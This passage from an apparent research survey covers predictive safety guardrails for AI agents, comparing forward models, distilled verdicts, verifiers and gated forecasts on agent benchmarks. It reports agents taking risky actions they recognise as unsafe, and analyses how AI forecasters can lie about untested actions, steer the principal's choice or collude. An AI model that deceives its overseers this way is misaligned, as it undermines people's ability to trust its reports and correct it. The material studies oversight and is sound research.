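Madapathi tested the planner on seven random environments with 10 or 20 variables. The safety condition always concerned a variable that many others affect, so the model had to follow indirect effects. The violation score is 0 for the planner with the exact equations and 1 for the planner that assumes nothing will change. If the first broke the condition 10 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, a score of 0.25 would mean breaking it 15 percent of the time.

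| Test | Separate rule for each variable | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The difference in the first row is within the noise. The difference in the second row is more convincing, because no model had been trained on an action that set two variables. For the ordinary models in this table, the planner overwrote the variable that the action sets and left the model to predict only what follows. This simple correction removed much of their disadvantage, and any designer who knows which variables an action sets can apply it.

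The choice of variables mattered more than the rule for setting them. When Madapathi's model used the observed variables, replacing the exact $do$ rule with a learned one changed the score only from 0.25 to 0.26. When the model had to learn its own latent variables, it became the worst planner of all, scoring 0.68 on the smaller environment and 0.90 on the larger one. An instruction to set the third variable was applied to the third latent variable, which might not represent the same thing. Latent variables don't always cause this failure, since one version that also trained on the outcomes of alternative actions scored 0.20.

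The first version of the paper made a much stronger claim, reporting 36 times fewer safety violations than a standard neural network. Madapathi withdrew that claim after discovering that the original model had learned no causal links. To pass the original test, a model needed only the rule that setting a variable changes that variable. The standard network had failed because the test used values outside its training range.

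The new results come from small artificial environments that suit the method, and none involve language-model agents. The planner also treats each forecast as certain. If it predicts 79.9 degrees and the limit is 80, it takes the action, so even a small forecasting error can lead to an unsafe action.

### Distilling a forecast into a verdict

A robot choosing its next movement can't wait long for a forecast. One earlier method simulates future states and has an image-reading model evaluate them, which takes about 3.7 seconds per decision. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to 0.26 seconds by doing the heavy computation in advance.

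One method first runs a robot in a simulator and records many successes and failures. A large "teacher" model is then given the result of each movement, including the exact positions of the gripper and the objects and whether the robot completed the task. It writes a short description of the result and labels the movement positive or negative. A smaller "student" model learns to produce the same description and label before the movement happens. The student receives the planned movement and the *latent state*, a list of numbers in which the robot's controller summarizes the robot's surroundings, but no images.

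At each decision, the controller proposes five movements and the student judges all of them. The robot carries out one with a positive verdict. If there are none, it carries out one of the five anyway, so that it never stalls. The designer can allow more rounds of proposals before this happens, though this takes longer. Madapathi's planner instead defers when no candidate passes, which is safer only if doing nothing is safe.

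In three single-task tests, the larger of two student models raised the robot's success rate from 65 to 80 percent, from 80 to 85 and from 75 to 90. Each test had 20 episodes, so the gains were three, one and three episodes. Pappa and colleagues report an average verdict accuracy of 91.4 percent, which matches the average for these three tests. In five groups of more varied tasks, accuracy averaged about 87 percent. The robot improved on four groups, but on the largest, with 90 tasks, its success rate fell from 71.4 to 70.5 percent. Stricter filtering lowered it further because the student model rejected too many good movements.

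A negative verdict here means the robot is stuck, moving erratically or heading for failure. A movement that completes the task but knocks over a glass could still get a positive verdict, so these results measure competence more than safety. The student also can't warn about anything missing from the controller's summary, which might leave out a person's hand beside the drawer if no hand appeared in training.

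### What the forecasts leave out

Most of these forecasts leave out other people's reactions. A test website has no readers to complain about the report or pass it on. A learned forward model can predict a reaction only if its records include a variable for it, and a distilled verdict can reflect reactions only if the teacher's observations included them. A language model can describe how a patient might feel about being named, but it would be guessing, because it has little information about the people involved. SafePred's tests scored rule-following and task completion, so they don't show how good such guesses are.

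Effects outside the modelled system are also easy to miss. Suppose a partner organization copies the website every night. The test site won't show this, because the partner doesn't copy the test site. A forward model of the web server has no variable for the partner's archive, and a verdict based on the publishing agent's latent state will reflect the archive only if that state contains information about it. A language model's answer might include the general point that other sites sometimes copy pages, but it can't identify this partner unless someone has given the model that information.

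A method misses delayed effects that occur after the period it predicts. Someone can leave a copy running for a week, but has to guess what the agent and everyone else would do in that time. Madapathi's planner predicts three steps ahead, so it misses damage that occurs at the fourth step or depends on the agent's next action. Pappa and colleagues' student model evaluates one short burst of movement. SafePred's long-term forecast has no fixed end, but it covers only the effects that the language model happens to mention.

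Predicting a delayed effect can also require remembering much earlier events. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent sets up a graphics program that needs the computer's current video driver. Later, the agent plans to update the driver so it can train a model, but the update would break the graphics program. If a predictor receives only the last seven steps, those steps may not include the setup.

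Early in a run, the evidence needed to predict an action's consequences may not exist yet. When Xiong and colleagues gave their guardrail only the first quarter of each run, the rate of unsafe outcomes was 28 percent on average and 50 percent on the benchmark for long plans. The average was 7.2 percent when the guardrail could monitor the whole run.

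## Do AI agents act more safely when they can ask?

A forecast makes an agent safer only if the agent gets it, understands it and changes its choice when it should. A forecast could help even when the same language model makes the forecast and takes the action, because these models often identify a danger when asked about it but don't account for it when they act.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

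Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this difference in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model imitates the tools, so that nothing real gets deleted or sent. They ran agents on its 144 tasks and collected 934 runs, then kept 328 distinct runs in which the agent had done something risky. From each run they made three tests:

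1. In the *knowledge test*, the model reads a general description of what happened, such as an agent freeing up disk space by deleting files without checking whether they matter. It has to say whether this is risky.
2. In the *identification test*, the model reads the detailed record of the run, including the user's instructions and the tools' replies, and answers the same question.
3. In the *execution test*, the model takes over the run just before the risky action and chooses what to do next. It passes only if another language model gives its choice the highest safety score.

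The researchers tested nine models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek's V2.5 and R1. Every model passed at least 98 percent of the knowledge tests, but the models passed only 60 to 88 percent of the identification tests and 5 to 26 percent of the execution tests. The drop from identification to execution was about as large for the more capable models as for the others.

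These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that called everything risky would get full marks on the first two tests. The general descriptions also make the mistake easy to spot, since "without checking whether they matter" is itself a criticism. The execution tests start from situations where an agent had already gone wrong, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work.

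Tang and colleagues then added a verifier, the same language model in a separate role. Before the agent acts, the verifier checks for risky tool calls that the user hasn't confirmed. If it finds one, it rejects the action and gives a reason, and the agent proposes another action. The researchers also added an abstractor, which rewrites the run as a general description, like those in the knowledge test, before the verifier checks it. In one example, an agent was about to share financial data. The verifier alone flagged the range of dates, but with the abstractor it flagged that the user hadn't agreed to send sensitive information.

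| Agent's model | No help | Safety instructions | Verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Average of all eight models tested | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

The percentages are pass rates on the execution test. Tang and colleagues describe the result as a 55.3 percent reduction in risky actions. That figure is the percentage-point rise in the average pass rate, from 14.0 to 69.3 percent. Putting safety guidelines in the agent's instructions, without any query, was enough to produce more than half of that rise. The verifier added most for GPT-4o mini and least for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Average helpfulness scores were almost the same with the verifier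 as with the safety instructions.

This is good evidence that a separate check can bring out knowledge that a model fails to use while acting. It doesn't show that the agent would ask for the check, because the verifier ran automatically. It also doesn't show whether agents improved because of the explanation or because the verifier made them try again. The test included no harmless cases, so it couldn't measure how often the verifier raises false alarms. The models all date from early 2025 or before.

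Newer agents can still recognize a risk and act anyway. Zhao and colleagues recorded a run in which an agent handling a group reservation noted that checking with the provider first would be safer. The agent then authorized and submitted the reservation without waiting for the provider to answer its question.

### An accurate simulator that agents used badly

When asking is optional, the agent has to decide when to ask for a forecast and how to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested this with nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The models worked under three conditions: no mention of a simulator, an optional simulator, and instructions to simulate actions before taking them.

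The models performed four agent tasks: crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, finding an object in a building, moving things with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment in its current state, so poor forecasts can't explain the results. The models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator.

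| | No simulator | Optional simulator | Compulsory simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Average of all nine models | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Qian and colleagues summarize the drop in success rates on the agent tasks as up to 5 percent, but Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell by 8 percentage points when using the simulator was optional. Only the two GPT-5 models did better on average, and their gains were so small that they could be due to chance.

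The models differed widely in how often they used the simulator. In the agent tasks, Maverick used it at least once in nearly every run, GPT-5 in 21 percent of runs, and the smallest Qwen model in 7 percent. The rates below 1 percent that Qian and colleagues report come from the picture questions, where GPT-5 never used the simulator. The simulator for those questions was a video generator that sometimes produced faulty output, so not using it may have been sensible.

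Qian and colleagues also estimate that agents misused about 15 percent of the forecasts. Agents got stuck in loops, kept planning without making progress, or misread the simulation. In the picture questions, a model often simulated only its first guess, and a plausible-looking result then made it more confident in a wrong answer. They suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

It is hard to tell how often the simulator caused a failure, because each comparison used one run with the simulator available and one without it, and the outcome could change for other reasons. In the building task, the largest Qwen model used the simulator in only 0.3 percent of runs, but with it available, 15.3 percent of runs changed from failure to success and 15.7 percent changed from success to failure. The simulator can't have caused more than a few of these changes. Runs with more simulator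 calls succeeded less often, but this may be because agents ask more when a task is going badly.

A shortage of turns is a simpler, partial explanation for the steep losses in the compulsory condition. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulated step uses up one of the agent's turns, and a run ends after 15. When GPT-4o mini had to simulate, it averaged 12.3 simulation calls per run, and its runs averaged 14.4 steps. That left about two turns for acting, with at most three moves in each. With so few turns, an agent can fail even if it understands every forecast perfectly.

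The instructions may have made the forecasts less useful too. In the frozen lake task, they described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", although this simulator was exact. That description would suit most other predictors. The experiment also measured success, so an agent that avoided every hole but ran out of turns counted as a failure.

### Advice and gates compared

Zhao and colleagues measured safety as well as success for agents with no forecasts, advisory forecasts and gated forecasts. The digital workflows came from a benchmark called HarnessAudit and the household jobs from one called IS-Bench. Each cell below gives the results in the order none, advisory, gated.

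| Agent's model | Digital: safety score | Digital: completion score | Household: finished | Household: finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6% | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6% | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2% | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2% |
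| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0% | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0% |

In the digital workflows, the gate raised the safety score of all four agents, by 6.7 points on average, while the completion score fell by 3.6. Advice raised the safety score of two agents and lowered that of the other two. In the household jobs, the gate clearly helped only Gemini.

The household measure is harder to satisfy, because a run counts only if the agent finishes the job and the checks confirm that it did so safely. The digital safety score only subtracts points for violations, so an agent that stops working can still score very well.

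Small differences in the table don't mean much. Without forecasts, the Qwen agent scored 76.8 for digital safety in the table, and 78.8 and 77.4 in two further tests. In the household jobs, GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast when forecasts were advisory, yet its rate of safe finishes was 5.5 percentage points lower than without forecasts. That drop must reflect chance or the mere presence of the option. Gemini's rise of 12.6 points is much larger than that drop, but most of the other household changes are not.

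Additional tests with Qwen used Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as predictors, to check whether an agent gets better warnings from a model that doesn't share its blind spots. With these predictors, the gate raised Qwen's safety score by 2.7 and 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 when Qwen predicted for itself. Advice lowered the safety score with all three predictors, by between 3.4 and 5.9 points.

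### Why advice did so little

The agents with optional forecasts often didn't ask for one. In the digital workflows, they requested at least one forecast in 25 to 47 percent of tasks, depending on the model. In the household jobs, they did so in 0 to 16 percent.

When the agents asked in the digital workflows, they changed their proposed action 88 to 95 percent of the time. But Zhao and colleagues recorded corrections from unsafe to safe at rates of only 0 to 20 percent. The two rates have different denominators, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, an experimenter who counted only changed actions would have thought the advice was working very well.

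A reassuring forecast can also lead an agent to stop checking for itself. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the predictor before filing it, because filing would be irreversible. The predictor found no violation, noting that the text contained no raw personal data. The agent had no reason to doubt this answer and filed the report unchanged, but the benchmark recorded a breach of a rule on access to neighbouring cases.

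A gate removes the need to ask, but the agent still has to find a safer alternative when an action is blocked. In one household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the predictor recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip couldn't be switched off, so it proposed pouring again. The danger hadn't changed and the predictor's assessment still mentioned the live strip, but the predictor now put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

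Under the gate, GPT-5.6-Terra also failed at a larger share of the household actions it attempted (13 percent, up from 6), for example because a precondition wasn't met. One drawback of gating is that agents try alternatives that don't work.

Gating also used more tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) than no prediction did. It averaged about 850,000 per task in the digital workflows, or 6.3 times as many, and about 141,000 in the household jobs, or 3.2 times as many. Advice doubled the number of tokens in the digital workflows but added only 2 percent in the household jobs, where the agents hardly used it.

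### How many harmful actions the predictors caught

Some of these failures began with the forecasts. Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors separately on recorded runs. Each predictor received the history up to some point and a candidate action, and had to predict whether that action, or a specified later one in the recording, broke a rule. The later action was up to five steps ahead in the digital workflows and up to two in the household jobs.

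Many predictors had high accuracy but low risk recall. This can happen because most actions are harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful, and a predictor flags 20 of them along with 10 harmless ones. It is right 96 percent of the time, but its recall is only 40 percent, well below the 68 percent that made an answer worth using in the publishing example.

For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action, even where accuracy stayed about the same. The predictors also became worse at identifying which rule an action would break. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall in the digital workflows when it judged a future step directly, and some household results recovered at later steps.

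At a longer horizon, a predictor must guess what the agent will do next as well as whether that would be harmful. If the agent in the recording drafts a report, inspects it and then publishes it with names in it, a predictor that expects the agent to redact the names will miss the violation, even if it can correctly judge the consequences of publishing them. Low recall at long horizons is therefore weaker evidence that a predictor misjudges consequences than low recall on the candidate action itself, but a guardrail meant to prevent delayed harm must predict both the agent's later actions and their consequences.

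Predicting one step at a time didn't reliably help. For Qwen3.5-27B with the full rules, at the longest horizon in the digital tasks, it had higher accuracy but lower recall than judging the distant step directly. Access to the rules could matter more. In the household tasks, recall was often weak when the predictors had only general safety guidance or rules from other tasks.

### What the gate does without the forecast

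Even a gate with poor forecasts might make an agent safer, just by making it stop and think again. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecast matters by altering what the gate returned in the digital workflows.

In one version, the predictor still decided which actions to block, but the agent received an irrelevant remark, such as that the workspace contained several folders, instead of the explanation. This version also removed the numerical risk score, the rules and the suggested alternatives. Other versions left the explanation empty, replaced it with uninformative text of about the same length, or scrambled its key words.

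With the irrelevant remarks, the Qwen agent scored 88.6 for safety, higher than the 85.1 it scored with real explanations. But its completion score fell to 71.9, compared with 82.4. The effect of gating on this agent therefore divides into two parts:

| Change | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gate and its verdicts, with irrelevant explanations | +11.8 | −11.7 |
| Replace these with the real explanations and advice | −3.5 | +10.5 |
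| Total effect of the ordinary gate | +8.3 | −1.2 |

The explanations account for none of Qwen's gain in safety, but they recovered most of the lost work. An agent that learns only that it can't publish the report may give up, while one that also learns about the names in the appendix can redact them and publish. The gate without explanations lowered completion by one point for each point of safety gained, and the ordinary gate lowered it by about 0.15. This fits the earlier results for SafePred, which detected risky actions only slightly better than a reactive guardrail but helped its agent complete many more tasks.

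GLM-5.3-Flash also scored higher on safety and lower on completion when its feedback was empty, irrelevant or scrambled. The same changes lowered both scores for Gemini, so the explanations may have made that agent safer. However, Gemini gained only 2.7 points from the ordinary gate, which is too little to tell with any confidence how much the explanations contributed.

The first row of the Qwen table combines two effects. The gate made the agent stop and revise, and it used the forecast to choose which actions to stop. Separating these effects would require a gate that blocks the same number of actions at random, and none of the tests included one. Anywhere from none to all of Qwen's 11.8 points could come from choosing the right actions to block.

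The closest test reversed the forecasts, so the gate let risky actions through and blocked harmless ones. In the table below, "After" means the gate ran each candidate action in a separate copy of the environment and used the real result instead of a forecast. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score.

| Agent's model | No gate | Ordinary forecasts | Reversed forecasts | After a real test |
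|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 13.7 | 84.7 / 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 73.8 / 78.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Every agent got its highest safety score when the forecasts were reversed. Since most actions are harmless, a reversed gate blocks most of an agent's actions, and an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules. A high safety score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that the forecasts were right. The completion scores show that the direction of the forecast matters a great deal for getting work done, but the reversed gate probably blocked many more actions than the ordinary one, so the comparison isn't matched.

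The real tests help show what more accurate forecasts could achieve. Qwen and GLM had about the same safety scores with real tests as with ordinary forecasts, so inaccurate forecasts don't seem to have been what limited these agents' safety. Gemini's safety score was 12.9 points higher than with no gate, nearly five times its gain from ordinary forecasts, and its completion score didn't fall. This is the best evidence in these experiments that accurate information about an action can make an agent safer without making it less useful, but it comes from one model on one benchmark.

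Violations remained even with real results. The test covers only the candidate action, and only the rules that someone has written a check for. An agent can take a safe step, learn that it was safe, and later do something that makes the precaution useless.

### Training agents to use forecasts

The agents tested by Qian and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues had no special training in when to ask. Agents in several 2026 papers received such training, but those papers measure whether agents succeed, not whether they avoid harm.

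Han and Qian (2026), in *WM-R1*, trained small models to operate phone apps. While reasoning, the agent can call a world model, which draws the screen that a proposed tap would produce. In training, the agent makes several attempts at the same task and gets a reward for success, a reward for efficiency, and a reward that depends on how its number of calls compares with the average for those attempts. Before weighting, the reward for calls works out as follows:

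| Outcome | No calls | Average number of calls | Twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Task fails | −1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The agent does best if it succeeds without asking and worst if it fails without asking. Asking helps it on hard tasks and hurts it on easy ones, so it has a reason to learn to tell them apart.

On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the larger of two trained agents succeeded 39.8 percent of the time. The same base model succeeded 22.4 percent of the time without help, and 28.7 percent when it could compare simulated outcomes but hadn't been trained to. A similar agent trained by reinforcement learning without a world model reached 30.8 percent. Han and Qian also trained their agents in the world model instead of on a real phone, so not all of the improvement comes from better questions.

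*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose how many steps to look ahead, including none, and subtracts a penalty for each step. The agent first learns from expert runs, where the best choice is the number of steps that makes the expert's next action look most likely, after the penalty. It then improves by trial and error.

Without this training, Liu and colleagues' method raised a Qwen model's success rate on the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld to 36 percent, from 17 percent with an ordinary prompting method. That seems to conflict with Qian and colleagues' results, but Liu and colleagues' world model had learned partly from expert runs in the same environment, so it could supply knowledge that the untrained agent lacked. Their method also makes the agent reflect on each imagined future before it acts. The fully trained version succeeded on 85.1 percent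 of tasks, but a method that teaches the agent to predict its environment as part of ordinary training reached 82.8 percent, so much of the benefit may come from learning how the environment works.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses that kind of learning. The agent first practises predicting what its actions will do, with less practice on the easy cases, and then trains on completing tasks. An agent trained this way can do some of the forecasting itself and doesn't have to decide whether to consult a separate predictor.

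Rewarding an agent for asking less could be dangerous if the training counts only finished tasks. Publishing a report with forty names in the appendix would count as a success, and Han and Qian's rule would give the agent the highest reward for doing it without asking. To learn to ask first, the agent would need training that counts exposing the names as a failure and includes enough of these cases for a rare harm to affect what it learns.

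## Can a prediction about an action not yet taken be trusted?

Even rewarding a predictor for accuracy can train it badly. People can check a forecast about an action only if someone takes that action. If an agent compares two actions and takes one, nobody finds out what the other would have done, so a false forecast about it doesn't reduce the predictor's reward.

### How a lie goes untested

Economists study this with a *principal*, who chooses an action, and an expert, who forecasts what each action would do. The expert can be a person or an AI. Suppose action A would succeed with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1, and only the expert knows this. The principal takes the action with the better forecast, then charges the expert a penalty for squared error:

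$$(p-o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability of success for the action taken, and $o$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability is $q$, the expert expects to pay

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The second term is zero when the expert is honest. This makes squared error a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that experts do best on average by reporting what they believe. But the first term depends on which action the principal takes, which the expert can influence.

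An honest expert reports a 0.6 chance of success for A and 0.1 for B. The principal takes A, and the expert expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the expert instead reports 0.05 for A, the principal takes B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The lie cuts the principal's chance of success from 60 to 10 percent, and nobody ever tests it because A is never taken. The expert benefits from the lie even with no other reason to prefer B, because B's outcome is easier to predict than A's.

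The expert's record won't reveal the problem either, because over many such decisions, about 10 percent of the actions the expert gives a 10 percent chance of success will succeed.

An expert can also lie about one action to get credit for correcting the forecast for another. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a *decision market*, in which traders forecast the results of each action and the principal acts on the final forecasts. The market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast, but only for the action that the principal takes. In the paper's example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5, but the last trader knows that solar's real chance is 1/3. If the trader reports this honestly, the company picks wind, and the trader earns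 nothing because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the trader reports the 1/3 but also falsely claims that wind can't make a profit, the company picks solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9.

A gate hides its errors in a similar way. In the earlier example of 1,000 reports, the agent published 830, of which 20 were harmful, and held back 170. The log shows the 20 that the predictor missed, but not how many of the 170 would have done harm. Recall is 80 percent if 80 of them were harmful and zero if none were. The log would be the same in either case, so an operator can't work out recall or the false alarm rate without checking some blocked actions in another way.

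### Choosing at random

The principal can remove the incentive to lie by giving every action some chance of being the one taken, then dividing the penalty by that chance. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, proved which scoring rules reward honesty for any given way of choosing, including random ones. The reason this repair works is simple, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show. If the principal takes action $j$ with probability $\phi_j$, and $s_j$ is the expected penalty for the forecast about that action, the expert expects to pay

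$$\sum_j \phi_j \cdot \frac{s_j}{\phi_j} = \sum_j s_j$$

The probabilities of taking each action cancel out of the expert's expected penalty, so the expert gains nothing by changing them. Suppose the principal takes the better-looking action 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. An honest expert has an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. An expert who falsely reports 0.05 for A has an expected penalty of about 0.63, because the principal sometimes takes A and the false report is then scored.

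Taking B one time in ten to keep the expert honest lowers the principal's chance of success from 60 to 55 percent. The principal could take B only one time in a thousand, but would then have to multiply the penalty by a thousand whenever B came up. If B succeeded against the odds, an honest expert's penalty would be 810 instead of 0.81. An AI in training would also need far more examples, because it would rarely see a result for B.

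Choosing actions at random becomes unacceptable when one of them could be catastrophic. To keep the predictor's forecasts about publishing an unredacted report reliable, the agent would sometimes have to publish one and check the result, even after a forecast that this would almost certainly expose forty people. If the chance of publishing were one in a thousand per decision, the agent would probably publish at least once in a thousand decisions.

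The principal also can't rely on announcing a random choice while secretly excluding the dangerous action. An expert who guesses this can lie about that action safely, since the prediction will never be tested. If the action is taken and the catastrophe is large enough, nobody may be left to impose the penalty.

If the principal chooses an action without randomness, no scoring rule gives the expert a definite reason to be honest about every action, a result Chen and Kash attribute to Othman and Sandholm. The principal can still pursue the weaker goal of taking the best action and getting a true forecast for it.

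### Changing what the expert is paid for

One way to do this is to reward success as well as accuracy. Chen and Kash give a rule that amounts to keeping the squared-error penalty and adding a bonus of 1 if the action succeeds. The honest expert then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while the one who gets B chosen has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. Under this rule, the principal can always take the better action.

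But this gives the expert a stake in the result. With more than two outcomes, the principal has to put a value on each, and any mistake in those values becomes part of the expert's incentive. For example, if success means publishing a report and receiving no complaints within a week, the expert gains from an action that stops complaints from arriving.

Some experts already have a stake in the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, and a weather forecaster who gets a kickback if the mayor rents the hall. Suppose the kickback is worth 0.3, the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 20 percent, and the mayor will rent the hall if the forecast is 50 percent or more. Exaggerating to 50 percent raises the forecaster's expected penalty for inaccuracy from 0.16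 to 0.25, but the kickback is larger than that increase, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating.

Boutilier's solution is to adjust the forecaster's pay to cancel out any stake in the decision. The mayor could subtract 0.3 whenever she rents the hall, so that an honest forecast again earns the forecaster the most. This works only if she knows what the decision is worth to the forecaster. If she thinks the kickback is 0.25 and subtracts only that, the forecaster still gains 0.05 from the hall and will exaggerate the chance of rain when it is really between about 28 and 50 percent. Boutilier proves general limits on the harm such a mistake can do.

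The method also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event. It rains or stays dry wherever the ceremony is, so the mayor can always find out whether the forecast was right. Compensation therefore doesn't fix the problem with A and B. It is more relevant to an AI that forecasts the results of its own proposals and gets credit for finishing the task. The designers of such an AI may not know what it has learned to want, even though they know what reward they gave it.

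Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, have experts forecast the principal's private evidence about an action, such as the result of a rough test. The principal scores the forecasts against that evidence instead of the action's outcome. The experts' pay then doesn't depend on which action she takes, so she can always take the best one.

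Suppose the test is positive two thirds of the time for actions that would succeed and one third of the time for actions that would fail. An expert who gives A a 0.6 chance of success should forecast a positive test with probability

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.53$$

For B, the same calculation gives about 0.37. The principal can work backwards from these numbers to 0.6 and 0.1, but an error of one percentage point in the forecast becomes an error of three points in her estimate.

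The method assumes that, given the true outcome, the principal's evidence is independent of the experts' evidence. If she has no evidence, she can get it from one expert by offering a share of her profit, or from two experts by rewarding them for agreeing with each other while penalizing blind agreement. In either case, the people who supply the evidence must not collude with the forecasters.

As a proxy for publishing, the agent could run both the accepted and the blocked candidates on a test site and score the predictor on all of them. But the predictor would then learn to forecast what happens on the test site. If that site has no subscribers, a predictor that correctly predicts a harmful email to subscribers would get no credit for it.

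### Competing predictors

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) has predictors compete with each other. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. The principal takes the action with the most favourable forecast from any predictor.

With two predictors that both know the truth about A and B, and report B's chance correctly as 0.1, the possible results are:

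| Forecasts for A | Action taken | Expected penalties | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 0.6 | A | 0.24 and 0.24 | None |
| Both report 0.05 | B | 0.09 and 0.09 | None |
| One reports 0.6, the other 0.05 | A | 0.24 and 0.54 | 0.30 to the honest one |

If both predictors lie, they benefit equally from an easy question, so neither gains an advantage over the other. Either could do better by telling the truth about A. Overstating B's chance of success also fails, because the principal would take B and the other predictor would win by having forecast that B would probably fail.

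Hudson proves that with zero-sum scoring, the principal takes the best action and every forecast for that action is true in every equilibrium, meaning any situation where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecast. He also proves that no other kind of scoring can do this unless the principal assigns values to outcomes. To get honest forecasts about more actions, the principal can choose at random among those she would be willing to take, so she never has to risk a catastrophic one.

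The proofs assume that all the predictors have the true probabilities and optimize only their scores. If two copies of a model miss a danger because they share a blind spot, neither scores worse than the other. If two predictors both have an incentive outside the scoring that favors B, they can deliberately give the same false prediction and still score zero, as long as B is worth more to each than the 0.30 it could gain by defecting.

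Acting on the most favourable forecast is also hard to accept when predictors disagree about a serious harm. If one predictor gives a 50 percent chance of exposing someone and the other gives zero, a principal following this rule has to believe the second. In theory this disagreement shouldn't happen, but in practice it would be a good reason to hold back. Hudson admits that principals may find it hard to commit to such optimism, and shows that with two predictors they can use the average instead.

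He tested the idea with small neural networks that forecast eight outcomes for eight possible actions. In training, the networks could improve their scores by influencing which action was chosen. Ordinary training produced the most accurate forecasts for the actions taken, but accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the principal's results both kept improving.

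Competition also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. It reduced steering faster and by more than removing the incentive did, but only when the two competing forecasts differed. These are toy experiments, and Hudson leaves realistic environments and predictors with different information to future work.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Besides influencing the choice between A and B, a forecast can change what people do after reading it. Most work on scoring rules assumes this doesn't happen, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if it affects the event it is about.

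Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI reports probability $p$, the actual probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

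The three self-fulfilling forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues call these *fixed points* and treat them as the standard of honesty because each matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is published. But the bank's customers would much prefer one of them to the others.

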